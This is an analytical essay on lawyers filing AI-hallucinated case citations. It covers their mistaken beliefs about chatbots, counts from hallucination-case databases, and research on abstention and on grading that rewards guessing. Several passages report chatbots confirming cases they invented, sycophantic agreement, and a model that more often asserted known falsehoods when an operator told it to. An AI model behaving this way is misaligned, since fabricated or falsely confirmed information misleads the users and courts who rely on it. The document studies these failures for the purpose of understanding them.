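The first is a low estimate of the error rate. Earlier success is a poor guide to that rate. If a chatbot gets one answer in 20 wrong, the chance of getting 30 right answers in a row is still about 21%. As with Cohen and Bard, right answers to everyday questions are also weak evidence about the accuracy of citations. A small risk also adds up over a long brief. A lawyer who thinks each citation has a 2% chance of being false may feel fairly safe, but in a brief with 60 citations the chance of at least one false citation is about 70%, if the errors are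 independent.

The second mistaken belief is that hallucinations happen only when the law is obscure or the user asks for something that doesn't exist. Reeves wanted support for what he thought was a well-established position, according to ABA Journal's *AI-hallucinated cases end up in more court filings*. If a rule is settled, many cases must state it, so finding one seems like a clerical job. But a model can state a rule correctly and still get the citation wrong, because the Westlaw number of a minor decision is arbitrary and can't be inferred from the rule. Experts are especially prone to this belief because they are often right about the law and take this as a sign that the citation is right too.

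The third is that an experienced lawyer would notice a fake. Lunsford's quick scan makes more sense if he expected serious problems to stand out. A careful reader of the invented opinions in *Mata* would have found plenty of signs that they were fake, but Reeves added only citations and short descriptions. These were in the right format and supported a correct statement of law, so they contained very little that an experienced lawyer could recognize as wrong.

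It seems more likely that Reeves thought the citations were probably real, or did not think about it at all, than that he knew the odds were bad and took the chance. Justice Bacon suspected Aarons of something like the latter. Furman's reasoning about Cohen counts against it here, because Johnson's lawyers were likely to look up the cases, and did so within about a week. A partner with Westlaw on his computer had little to gain by filing citations he thought were probably fake.

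Getting caught does not reliably correct these beliefs either. Above the Law's *Am Law 100 Firm Accused Of Filing Brief Riddled With AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports a new accusation against Gordon Rees, a large firm that had already spent more than $50,000 remedying an earlier incident. The accusation is not a finding, and different lawyers at the firm may have been involved. If it is true, the firm had learned about the risk, but the person preparing the brief either did not know about it or knew and did not change how they worked.

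## How the explanations compare and how far to believe them

Six mistaken beliefs about language models come up in these proceedings. Each would have been roughly true of an older technology, and each gave the person who held it a reason to skip a particular check.

| Mistaken belief | Older technology of which it was true | Check it led people to skip | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| It retrieves cases | Search engines and case databases | Looking up whether the case exists | *Mata* |
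| It can vouch for its own answers | Databases, where a repeated lookup brings back the same stored record | Looking up the case somewhere else | Rahman |
| A second AI program is a check | Citation checkers that compare each reference with a publisher's records | Looking up the case in court records | *Flycatcher*, *JNE24* |
| Tools sold for legal work are safe | Law reports and databases compiled by editors | Finding and reading the decision | *Wadsworth*, *Hussein* |
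| It only edits or summarises | Spellcheckers, and software that copies out selected passages | Comparing the result with the original | *Noland*, the New Mexico appeal |
| This is not AI | Lists of search results, and grammar checkers that only mark errors | Opening the source | *Ayinde*, *Murray* |

Rahman is the barrister who insisted that an invented case was genuine because ChatGPT had confirmed it. Matthew Reeves of *Johnson v. Dunn* is not in the table because he never claimed to have mistaken ChatGPT for anything else.

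One person can hold several of these beliefs at once. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes how lawyers for the insurer State Farm admitted that eight of their filings cited nonexistent cases. The lawyer who had used the AI, a legal platform, said she believed it was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations itself. If that had been true, she would have been fairly safe from invented cases. She was mistaken about how one product worked, and she could have asked the vendor.

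### What the case databases count

These proceedings are unusually well documented, so they are a poor guide to how common each belief is. Several researchers keep much larger sets of cases, but these collections mainly record who filed the false material and how the court responded.

The largest database of these cases is Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes decisions where the court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material, and some where AI use was only alleged. It had 712 cases in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, and 2,334 by late November 2026.

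New cases seem to be slowing down. Robert gives figures of 462, 435 and 376 for the first three quarters of 2026, and 117 so far for the fourth. Some of this decline may only reflect delays in finding cases. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the total leaves 944 from earlier years, 232 more than the database held in December 2025. Charlotin was adding five or six cases a day at the time, too few to account for all of them by the end of that month, so he must have found some older decisions later. The counts for recent quarters will probably grow in the same way.

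Charlotin attributes most of the fall to better models and tools, but Demir cites a study in which citation hallucination rates did not consistently decline across eight generations of ChatGPT models. If Charlotin is right about the fall, we can infer little from it about lawyers' beliefs. A lawyer who mistakes a chatbot for a search engine will get caught less often when the chatbot does search, and may become more convinced that it is one.

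The UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession instead searched official records in ten countries for cases up to September 2025 where the court noted that a party had used or might have used generative AI. It found 520 cases, of which 351 involved people representing themselves and 139 (27%) involved lawyers. The rest involved experts, other third parties and judges.

Lawyers are a minority in other collections too. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, by Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025), cites a tracker that had documented 1,345 incidents by April 2026, 509 of them involving lawyers. The barrister Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally attributes 18% of British entries to lawyers and places another 18% in mixed or unclear categories. Lee warns that these percentages do not show which group makes more errors. That comparison would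 require knowing how many documents each group files with AI's help.

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn studied only American lawyers. She downloaded Charlotin's data in October 2025, removed cases in which people represented themselves, and read the orders in the remaining 114. Where an order did not identify the lawyer or the firm, she checked the court's files.

She counted 129 firms and government offices. Half were solo practices, and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. The lawyer represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases, and 18 of those involved some version of ChatGPT. Westlaw's AI tools came up in six, Claude in five and Lexis's tools in three.

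Pfefferkorn herself calls the American legal profession "dominated by small and solo practices", so much of that 90% may reflect how common such firms are. Her count of tools also depends partly on what lawyers told the courts, and at least one, Laci Hamilton, wrongly blamed Westlaw.

All of these collections miss mistakes that nobody noticed or recorded. The UNSW researchers call theirs the "tip of the iceberg", because opponents and court staff sometimes resolve a problem before any hearing, and many courts publish only selected decisions. American court files are easier to search, which is one reason so many known cases are American.

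The known cases are very rare as a share of all litigation. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares the 955 or so that Charlotin had then recorded with about 40 million American cases filed since the start of 2023, a rate of one in 41,000. But most of those 40 million probably never involved a brief written with AI. Nobody knows the rate among briefs written with AI, which is the one that matters to a lawyer deciding whether to check.

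### Nobody has counted the beliefs

There seems to be no published study that sorts lawyers' explanations by what they believed about the software, although two groups of journalists have come close to doing this.

In 2025, 404 Media started from Charlotin's database, which then had about 410 cases, and bought court records for dozens of American cases in which a lawyer had formally explained or apologised. It also wrote to the lawyers, but few answered. The reporters found that lawyers most often blamed their assistants.

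The article prints twelve of these explanations. Six attribute the drafting or research to someone else, such as a paralegal, a law clerk or a hired brief writer. Four, including Hamilton's, describe a misunderstanding of the software. Of the other two, one concerns an internet outage and the other a petition that the lawyer called a "legal experiment". Journalists chose these twelve, so they are not a representative sample, but they match the article's overall finding.

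Belanger's review for Ars Technica, *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted*, covers 23 cases that ended in sanctions. The most common excuse was that the lawyer did not know anybody had used AI for the filing, and lawyers who gave this excuse usually blamed a subordinate. Another common excuse was not knowing that chatbots hallucinate. The two reviews agree, but both drew on Charlotin's database, so they are not independent.

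Their shared finding, that lawyers most often blame a paralegal, is a problem for anyone studying mental models. A lawyer who does this describes a belief about the paralegal. The belief that matters most is the paralegal's idea of what the software did, but none of the six accounts includes the paralegal's own explanation of it.

*After the Hallucination* (2026), by the legal analyst Adam Feldman (not the Steven Feldman of *Flycatcher*), is the closest thing to a systematic study. He reviewed 100 recent American cases involving lawyers and recorded how the lawyers behaved after the error came to light. His categories, which include prompt admission, misleading explanations and blaming others, measure candour. They do not distinguish a lawyer who took ChatGPT for a search engine from one who thought it was only editing.

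Ranking the six beliefs by frequency is therefore mostly guesswork. The belief that a chatbot retrieves cases was probably the most common at first. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) reports that lawyers in the early cases repeatedly said that they were "unaware" AI could fabricate information or that they saw it as equivalent to a database like Westlaw.

Trust in legal products may have become more common as publishers and start-ups released more of them. James Johnson, an Alabama lawyer unconnected with *Johnson v. Dunn*, used a Microsoft Word add-in called Ghostwriter Legal. He told the court he knew ChatGPT was unreliable but had not expected the same of other legal AI tools, although the add-in's own information made clear that it ran on ChatGPT by default. Belanger also mentions an Oklahoma lawyer who asked ChatGPT to make his writing "more persuasive" and did not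 expect it to add new citations. Mostafavi said almost exactly the same thing in *Noland*.

There are fewer examples of the other beliefs. Ravinder Dhillon, a senior Crown prosecutor who cited an imaginary case to the High Court, may be a recent British one. The Guardian understands that the citation came from an AI response during an internet search, according to its report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory".

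The databases probably also undercount some beliefs more than others. Trust in a legal research product is more likely to lead to misgrounded citations, which are harder to spot than invented cases. Courts do catch many misgrounded citations, which Demir reports were involved in 933 of 2,203 matters in one public tracker. But courts almost certainly miss a larger share of them than of invented cases, and may miss a still larger share of invented testimony.

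### Reasons to doubt the explanations

Lying to a court is worse than misleading it through incompetence, as Folsom points out in a commentary on the Cohen case. Someone who suspected the citations were fake therefore has a strong reason to claim they had no idea.

Claiming ignorance does not always work. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas (2025) repeated the rule that a lawyer's good faith is "no shield" against sanctions under Rule 11. The claim has also become less useful since 2023, as judges have lost patience with it. Lawyers probably claimed ignorance too often in early cases, relative to what they really believed, and may now claim it too rarely.

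Adam Feldman found that lawyers who promptly admitted their error were much less likely to face serious consequences, while those who misled the court or blamed others were more likely to. The admissions may not have caused the lighter outcomes, since a small mistake is easier to admit and also brings a smaller penalty. Still, lawyers who hear about this pattern have good reason to be honest about facts a judge can check, such as whether they used ChatGPT, but less reason to be honest about what they believed, which a judge can rarely check.

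Some explanations have changed quickly. Innocent Chinweze, the New York lawyer who blamed malware for changing his citations, asked the court for time to bring in an expert on the hacking. After the lunch break he went back to his first account and said, perhaps truthfully, that he had used Copilot and had not realised it could make up cases.

Other judges have rejected explanations outright. One lawyer denied using AI and told a panel of justices that he had mistakenly uploaded a working draft from a computer that later malfunctioned (WYSU, 2026). The justices did not believe him and referred him for discipline. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended two immigration lawyers whose briefs cited nonexistent cases and contained fabricated quotations. According to Steptoe, the errors were later defended as typos, and the judges rejected that defense.

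Lawyers who reoffend also cast doubt on ignorance as the full explanation. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who cited a made-up precedent again after learning of his first and promising not to repeat it. Five lawyers appear in more than one of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases, but some of them may have filed their later briefs before receiving any warning about the first. William Panichi, for example, had four cases within 30 days.

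### Which explanations are most believable

An explanation deserves more trust if it rests on something recorded before the accusation, makes the lawyer look worse, or comes from someone with a reason to deny it. Support for the six beliefs varies considerably by these criteria.

The best-supported explanation is that professionals believe a chatbot retrieves cases, because Steven Schwartz typed his prompts before anyone had challenged him. There is also good evidence that people expect an editing tool to leave facts unchanged, mainly from the garbled citation in *Concord v. Anthropic*, which matched a real article. Jeff Hancock's account of his "[cite]" placeholders is plausible, but the judge decided without seeing his logs.

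The *JNE24* lawyer's embarrassing admission and Steven Feldman's early email are evidence that some lawyers believed a second AI program was a check. The evidence on legal products is mixed. Morgan & Morgan confirmed that its own platform had invented the cases in *Wadsworth*, but the evidence of what Ayala believed about the platform is second-hand.

When people say they did not realise they were using AI, their explanation is the hardest to believe in any particular case, although it is quite possible that many people make this mistake and almost none can prove it. Rahman's belief that ChatGPT could verify a case it had supplied is plausible, but one clear example is weak evidence.

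### What the share who plead ignorance can show

Even if somebody coded all the explanations and found that 80% of sanctioned lawyers pleaded ignorance, it would not follow that most lawyers who use AI misunderstand it. The following made-up example shows why.

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 lawyers who use a chatbot for research, some wrongly believe that it retrieves cases, and the rest know that it can invent them. Some lawyers in both groups file without checking, and one in ten of those gets caught with a fake case. Of the lawyers who get caught, all who were mistaken about the chatbot plead ignorance, and so do some who knew better.

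| | If few users are mistaken | If most users are mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken users | 1,000 (10%) | 6,000 (60%) |
| Mistaken users who file without checking | 45% | 20% |
| Informed users who file without checking | 5% | 10% |
| Mistaken users caught | 45 | 120 |
| Informed users caught | 45 | 40 |
| Informed users caught who falsely plead ignorance | 60% | 20% |
| All who plead ignorance | 72 of 90 (80%) | 128 of 160 (80%) |

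*Illustrative figures, not measurements.*

The courts would see 80% in both columns, even though the second has six times as many mistaken users. In the first column, only half of the lawyers who got caught and a tenth of all users were really mistaken.

In general, let m be the share of users who are mistaken, a and b the shares of mistaken and informed users who file without checking, and f the share of informed lawyers who falsely plead ignorance when caught. If both groups are equally likely to get caught after filing unchecked work, the share who plead ignorance is:

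(ma + f(1 − m)b) / (ma + (1 − m)b)

The court records could at best give the result of this formula, not the four quantities that go into it. Of those four, m would show how common the mistake is. A survey of lawyers who have not been in trouble could estimate m directly, and a study of how often lawyers check their citations would help estimate a and b.

### What professionals believe outside the courtroom

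Surveys suggest that the legal profession has known about the problem for some time. In a 2024 LexisNexis survey, 78% of legal executives called hallucinations a significant obstacle to adopting AI (cited in ACCC, 2026). Thomson Reuters asked professionals who opposed using generative AI in their daily work for their main reason. They chose accuracy and reliability nearly twice as often as the second most common reason, a lack of human touch (22%).

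These results seem to conflict with lawyers' claims that they had never heard of hallucinations, but the groups are different. The executives' companies can afford staff to keep up with AI, whereas half of the firms in Pfefferkorn's sample were solo practices. People who oppose using AI are also likely to worry about it most. Both companies sell AI research tools to lawyers, which gives them an interest in how the profession thinks about accuracy.

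The survey questions are also too general. Someone can worry about accuracy and still think a chatbot is a search engine, because search engines return plenty of inaccurate pages. To learn about mental models, a survey would have to ask something like "Where does the program get the cases it cites?" or "Could it give you a case that does not exist in any database?" Neither survey, as ACCC and Thomson Reuters describe them, asked anything that specific.

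Interviews can get closer to what professionals believe. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Cheong and colleagues interviewed 17 people with experience of public defence (legal representation for defendants who cannot afford a lawyer). Nobody faced a penalty for a wrong answer. All 17 had some experience of AI tools, but 59% had not used them for work. The interviewees generally insisted that a person must verify the output and, according to the study, saw only a limited role for AI in legal research.

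Some of the interviewees' remarks resemble beliefs from the hearings. One lawyer's office had told its staff to "stay away from it outside of Lexis or Westlaw", which implies that legal publishers' products are safe. The rule may have more to do with confidentiality, the interviewees' biggest worry, but a lawyer who hears it could easily conclude that the publishers' tools do not make things up.

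Another lawyer thought courts' orders to disclose generative AI were vague because nobody could agree on what counted, such as whether simple autocorrect did. That uncertainty makes it more plausible that someone could use AI in a familiar program and later sincerely deny it.

The 17 interviewees were a small group of volunteers, six of them law professors. The researchers emailed or messaged more than 150 lawyers, but few replied. People who agree to an hour's interview about AI have probably thought about it more than most. Still, the interviewees' caution is some evidence against the idea that nearly all lawyers misunderstand these tools.

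### Confidence and accuracy

A person can have a roughly correct picture of a language model and still trust it too much. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments that measured this with multiple-choice and short-answer questions. Participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated how likely the answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to its possible answers.

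The calibration gap is the difference between a model's confidence in an answer and people's confidence in it. If a model's probabilities imply a 60% chance that an answer is right, and readers put the chance at 80%, the gap is 20 percentage points. People tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were when they read the model's standard explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even where the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

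The researchers also found a discrimination gap, meaning that the model's own probabilities were a better guide to which answers were right than people's judgments were. So the model's calculations contained some useful information about its errors that readers did not get from its explanations.

These results are useful because the participants were not defending themselves. They also fit the hearings fairly well. A lawyer like Schwartz, who reads several fluent paragraphs about a case along with its citation, may well feel more certain that the case exists.

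The experiments are limited as evidence about lawyers because the participants were not lawyers preparing court filings, and they were judging whether answers were right, not whether sources existed. Lawyers are trained to doubt sources and have far more to lose than the participants did. It is unclear whether this training carries over to chatbots, and the hearings can't resolve the question because they include only lawyers for whom it failed.

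The calibration gap also suggests that the six beliefs in the table are not a complete list. The participants, and perhaps Reeves, may have been wrong only about how often a model is right. Telling people that chatbots can make things up should in principle correct the search-engine belief, but it would help much less with people who already know this and think it happens about once in a thousand answers.

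### Whether expensive databases are the real cause

A rival explanation is that small practices use chatbots because they cannot afford the alternatives, whatever they believe about how chatbots work. A good deal of evidence supports this. Most of the firms in Pfefferkorn's sample were tiny. Schwartz had a limited research subscription, Cohen had no Westlaw, and Steven Feldman had given up a service that had become too expensive. Panichi said he was tempted by AI while he was "between research software". An Iowa lawyer turned to AI tools after having trouble logging in to Westlaw.

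Lawyers who are not defending themselves against sanctions describe the same problem. Cheong and colleagues interviewed a lawyer who does public defence work without the support of an office and has no Westlaw subscription "just because I can't afford it". The only legal database this lawyer can use is Fastcase, which comes free with membership of the Washington State Bar. People representing themselves are usually worse off. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) cites decisions in which courts noted that these litigants lack commercial databases and often do not know that AI can fabricate cases.

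But cost is a much better explanation for using a chatbot than for not checking its answers. A lawyer who cannot afford Westlaw and knows that ChatGPT invents cases can look up most published decisions for free on CourtListener or Google Scholar. Citations that give only a Westlaw number are harder to check, and Steven Feldman had a fair point about those. Even so, a lawyer can leave out a case they cannot find.

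Cost was not the obstacle for James Johnson, because the Alabama State Bar provided him with Fastcase. He was working on a laptop at a hospital, where a family member was recovering from surgery, and found it "tedious to toggle back and forth" between programs. Ghostwriter Legal was already open in the sidebar of his document. The judge fined him $5,000. Johnson told Belanger that the court had made plainly wrong findings of fact and that he was appealing.

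Lawyers with paid subscriptions are a minority of those who get caught, but they are not as rare as they should be if cost were the main cause. Reeves, Ayala and Hamilton apparently all had Westlaw. Nine of the tool mentions in Pfefferkorn's sample are of AI tools from Westlaw and Lexis, which people generally have to pay for.

Small practices differ from large ones in other ways that could matter just as much. A lawyer working alone has no colleague to read the draft, no staff to check citations, and perhaps nobody to warn them about AI. Pfefferkorn suggests that overwork and a lack of support make these tools especially attractive to small offices. Cheaper databases would not fix these problems, though they would make checking easier for a lawyer who already meant to do it.

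Cost and mistaken beliefs probably work together. A lawyer without a good database has more reason to try a chatbot, and one who thinks the chatbot is a database has less reason to check its answers. Checking whether a case exists is quick. To avoid paying her opponents for the time they had spent on her fake citations, one lawyer argued that typing a citation into LexisNexis or Westlaw takes only 7.6 seconds. At that speed, a lawyer could check a brief with 60 citations in under eight minutes.

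## What a model should do when asked for a case or whether one is real

The two most important requests that lawyers in these proceedings made to chatbots were to find cases with useful holdings and to say whether a particular case was real. A chatbot can respond to each in four ways.

| Response | "Give me cases holding X" | "Is this case real?" |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from training alone | Names of cases, some of which may not exist | "Yes" or "no", without looking anything up |
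| Abstain | "I don't know of one" | "I don't know" |
| Search and report | The cases it found, with links, or "I found none in CourtListener" | The case printed at that volume and page, or "I found no match in this database" |
| Explain that it cannot check | "I can't look up cases here, so verify any that I name" | "I have no access to court records in this conversation" |

A model abstains when it declines to answer or says it doesn't know. Abstaining is much better than inventing a case, but it may do little to correct a lawyer's idea of how the software works. A lawyer who takes a chatbot for a search engine could read "I don't know of one" as a search that found nothing, and try another chatbot in the hope that it has more cases. The lawyer would probably find that idea harder to keep if the chatbot said it had not looked anything up.

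### Why a chatbot confirms its own inventions

The best-known example of a chatbot confirming a case it had invented is ChatGPT telling Schwartz that "Varghese" was real. That answer is likely for several reasons.

A model with no search tool can't look up a case to check whether it is real. It answers using the same parameters that produced the citation. If those parameters made a surname, an airline and the Eleventh Circuit a likely combination the first time, they will probably do so again.

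The earlier answer is also part of the text that the model continues. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, then had another model write two follow-up questions. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first answers reappeared in later ones. In the three subjects where the researchers required citations, error rates also rose as the conversation went on. The follow-ups were written to imitate ordinary conversation, not to challenge the references, so this is only indirect evidence about what happens when a user asks if a case is real.

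Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user or say what the user seems to want, also makes a model more likely to confirm that a case is real. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often like answers that agree with them. A lawyer who asks about a case already in a draft usually hopes it is real. But sycophancy cannot explain everything in Schwartz's exchange, because he also asked whether the other cases were fake, and a model that simply agreed with his wording would have answered yes.

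Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Sonnet 5 had "markedly improved" on hallucination and sycophancy compared with Sonnet 4.6. But in September it found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. Mythos 5.1 more often followed an operator's instructions to assert things it knew were false when it judged the harm to be low. Even a model with no sycophancy would have to guess about a case it could neither remember nor look up.

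### Asking for the authors instead

In 2023, when most chatbots could not search, researchers looked for ways to catch invented references using only the model itself. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) compared asking a model directly whether a reference exists with asking about the reference's details. The second method is based on how detectives interview witnesses separately and ask open questions to see whether the details agree.

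Six models each listed five titles on 200 computer science topics, which gave 1,000 titles per model. The researchers counted a title as invented if a search engine could not find it. GPT-4 invented 47% of its titles, and the model then behind ChatGPT invented 60%. They then tested every title in two ways:

- **Direct:** ask the model whether the reference exists, ten times for each of three wordings, and count how often it answers yes.
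- **Indirect:** ask in three separate conversations who wrote it, then have the same model estimate how far the lists of authors overlap.

For GPT-4, the two methods worked about equally well. Given a random real title and a random invented one, the simplest direct question gave the real one a higher score about 89% of the time, and the indirect question, which asks for authors, did so about 88% of the time. The indirect question worked better for ChatGPT and Meta's largest Llama model. Combining the methods worked best for every model.

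So these models did have some information about which of their references were invented. A lawyer who asks "is this real?" once gets much less of it than the researchers, who asked many times and counted the answers. They also asked who wrote each reference in separate conversations, where the model could not copy its previous answer.

A model can give consistent answers about a source it invented. GPT-4 made up a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, and in all three conversations it said that Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman wrote it. The answers agreed because the fake title was so close to that of their famous book, *Introduction to Operations Research*. Invented legal citations often resemble real ones in the same way. One in *Mata* listed the real *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* at a false place in the reports. Separate conversations might well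 agree on the parties and the court for a citation like that.

The method can also make a real source look fake. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different title, university and year. None gave the correct title or year, but the dissertation exists. Inconsistent details are evidence that a model lacks reliable information about a source, which is different from evidence that the source is fake.

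Agrawal and colleagues did not recommend their method for everyday checking. They called it only partly reliable and too expensive to be practical, and noted that searching an index of publications would be more accurate. The experiment is mainly useful for what it showed about the models.

### Familiar names and obscure ones

Later research supports the idea that models have some information about their own errors. Kalai and colleagues cite work showing that the numbers a model computes internally while processing text help predict whether a statement is accurate. It is less clear when a model will use that information to decline to answer.

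Fan and colleagues tested whether familiarity matters by asking models short questions about artworks and research papers. Some of these were real but obscure, such as works in local galleries or papers with fewer than 50 citations, and the researchers had made up the rest. Models were more likely to abstain on the made-up items and to hallucinate about the obscure real ones. The researchers' explanation is that a made-up title usually leaves no trace in the training text, while an obscure real one leaves just enough to prompt a guess.

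Models may have trouble spotting invented cases, because the names are usually partly familiar. Models build them from common surnames, real companies and real courts. To a model, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines" may resemble an obscure real case more than a made-up painting. This is a guess, since the experiment did not include court decisions.

Reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers, has mixed effects on abstention. In the same experiment, GPT-5.2 abstained more with reasoning turned on, but DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) cites an earlier study in which training models to reason worsened abstention by 24% on average. A lawyer therefore cannot assume that a model that reasons for longer is more likely to abstain when it has no case to offer.

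### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers grade models leads them to guess too often, just as exam grading leads students to bluff. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns zero, so the best strategy is always to guess.

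"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give partial credit, but its grading guide might still score an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained a hallucination. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an equally knowledgeable model that admits when it is unsure. Developers who tune their models to do well on these tests encourage guessing.

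The researchers think adding separate tests for hallucination would not solve this, because the main tests would still reward guessing. They propose that the main tests deduct points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. If *t* is the confidence a model should have before it answers, a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

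A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right can then expect this many points from answering:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

Answering has a positive expected score only when the model's confidence, *p*, exceeds the threshold, *t*. With *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 0.9/0.1, or 9 points.

| Chance that the answer is right | No penalty | *t* = 0.5, penalty 1 | *t* = 0.75, penalty 3 | *t* = 0.9, penalty 9 |
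|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

*Expected points from answering. Abstaining always scores zero. The paper prints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.*

A model that is 80% sure of a citation should give it under the first three schemes and abstain under the last. The rule works only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is 95% sure of citations that are right 80% of the time will keep answering under the last scheme and losing points.

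For court filings, even a 90% confidence threshold is far too low. A penalty of 99 points for a wrong answer would raise the threshold to 99%, but a brief with 60 citations, each with a 99% chance of being real, would still have about a 45% chance of including a fake if the errors are independent. Better grading could greatly reduce the number of fakes lawyers have to catch, but they would still need to look up every case.

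Giving the model a search tool does not remove the incentive to guess. A test that doesn't penalize wrong answers still rewards a model for naming a case when the search finds nothing useful.

### How often chatbots invent cases now

*Who Checks the Citations?* found that citation hallucinations have not steadily declined, a finding Demir cites. The researchers worked backwards from real filings with fake citations to write 92 prompts that might have produced them. They gave the prompts to eight models that had each been the default for free ChatGPT users at some point up to late 2025, and looked up more than 8,000 citations in CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name did not match the case at that volume and page.

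The rate of fake citations was around 25% for the early GPT-3.5 models. It fell to 1.23% for the best mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, an increase very unlikely to be due to chance. If the errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations would have about a 22% chance of containing at least one fake at the GPT-4o rate and about a 74% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate.

The models have improved a lot since *Mata*, but part of the improvement was later lost. The obscurity of the cases that newer models cite doesn't seem to explain the rise in the rate of invention. Newer models do cite less famous decisions than GPT-3.5 did, and a model is less likely to reproduce an obscure citation correctly, but GPT-4o cited the least famous cases of all and had the lowest rate of invention.

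Those figures leave out real cases that do not support the point. Fan and colleagues counted both kinds of error. They took most of their legal questions from the set Magesh and colleagues used to test legal research products, and told the models to cite a source for each factual claim. An automated judge then looked for each source and checked whether it supported the claim. For research papers, they reported bad references and unsupported claims separately.

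| Model | Legal claims with either error | Research claims with a bad reference | Research claims the source did not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no search | 33.5% | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2, web search | 35.6% | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8% | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Opus 4.5, web search | 33.0% | 7.0% | 29.5% |

*Figures from Fan and colleagues. GPT-5.2, from OpenAI, had reasoning turned on. Opus 4.5 is from Anthropic.*

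Web search cut Opus 4.5's legal errors by about a quarter. GPT-5.2's errors rose slightly, but the rise probably means little because the automated judge agreed with human reviewers on only about 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim. The results are clearer for research papers, where search removed most of the bad references but left many claims that went beyond their sources. If the same is true in law, a lawyer using a chatbot with search will see fewer invented cases and a larger share of real cases that do not support the claims they are cited for.

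Both models date from late 2025. For newer flagship models, the available results come from general knowledge tests. *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first on an index that balances factual recall against the tendency to invent facts, but only 15th on a separate measure of how often a model admits ignorance when it does not have the right answer.

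Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the other ten. A second model answers 50 correctly, abstains on 40, and guesses wrongly on ten. Users get ten false answers from each model, even though the second abstains on 80% of the questions it can't answer correctly and the first never abstains.

Newer models do not always abstain more often. Anthropic found that on factual questions without search, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. There seems to be no public comparison of these models on court decisions, with and without search.

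### When the right authority is missing

A lawyer who asks for cases holding X may be asking for cases that do not exist, as Schwartz possibly was. In October 2026, Demir tested what models do in a similar situation. The test used passages in which an American court cites a case and describes its holding in brackets. The model had to pick the hidden description out of five options. Demir added a sixth option, that none of the five was right. In 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, Demir also replaced the correct option with a similar holding from another case.

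Six ordinary language models still picked one of the holdings in 38% to 86% of those 1,670 passages, even though "none" was available. Most were small, cheap models, and Demir ran them on low reasoning settings where available, so flagship models may do better. A list of options may also encourage a model to choose one, but a lawyer's prompt can do the same, especially if it states the conclusion the cases must reach.

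Demir also tested "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a holding in only 30% of the passages where none was right, but it also abstained on 26% of the passages that did contain the right holding. Every ordinary model abstained on fewer than 8% of those.

Jev's caution made it only slightly more reliable overall than Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best ordinary model. Gemini picked a holding more often when none was right, but chose the wrong one less often when the right one was available. Demir's figures imply that Jev cited a wrong holding in about 18% of all the passages and Gemini in about 19%.

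Demir reduced wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4% of passages by accepting Gemini's answer only if a decision model agreed. However, people then had to review 12.7% of passages unnecessarily, up from 3.0%. Demir used disagreement between the models to decide which answers a person should check, whereas Steven Feldman in *Flycatcher* hoped that his AI tools would catch the errors for him.

How much review is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong citation is. If a wrong citation is ten times as bad as an unnecessary review, the best policy for most pairs of models sends more than half of the passages to a person and reduces wrong citations to about 2% or less. Demir chose the factor of ten only as an illustration, and it could be much higher for a lawyer facing a sanction.

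### Searching and reporting what turned up

If a user asks whether a case is real, a model with access to court records should look it up. *Who Checks the Citations?* measured how much this helps. The researchers inserted errors into excerpts from genuine appeal briefs, added some false case descriptions written by language models, and asked other models to find the errors. GPT-5 found 58% of them without tools and 84% when it could search CourtListener and the web.

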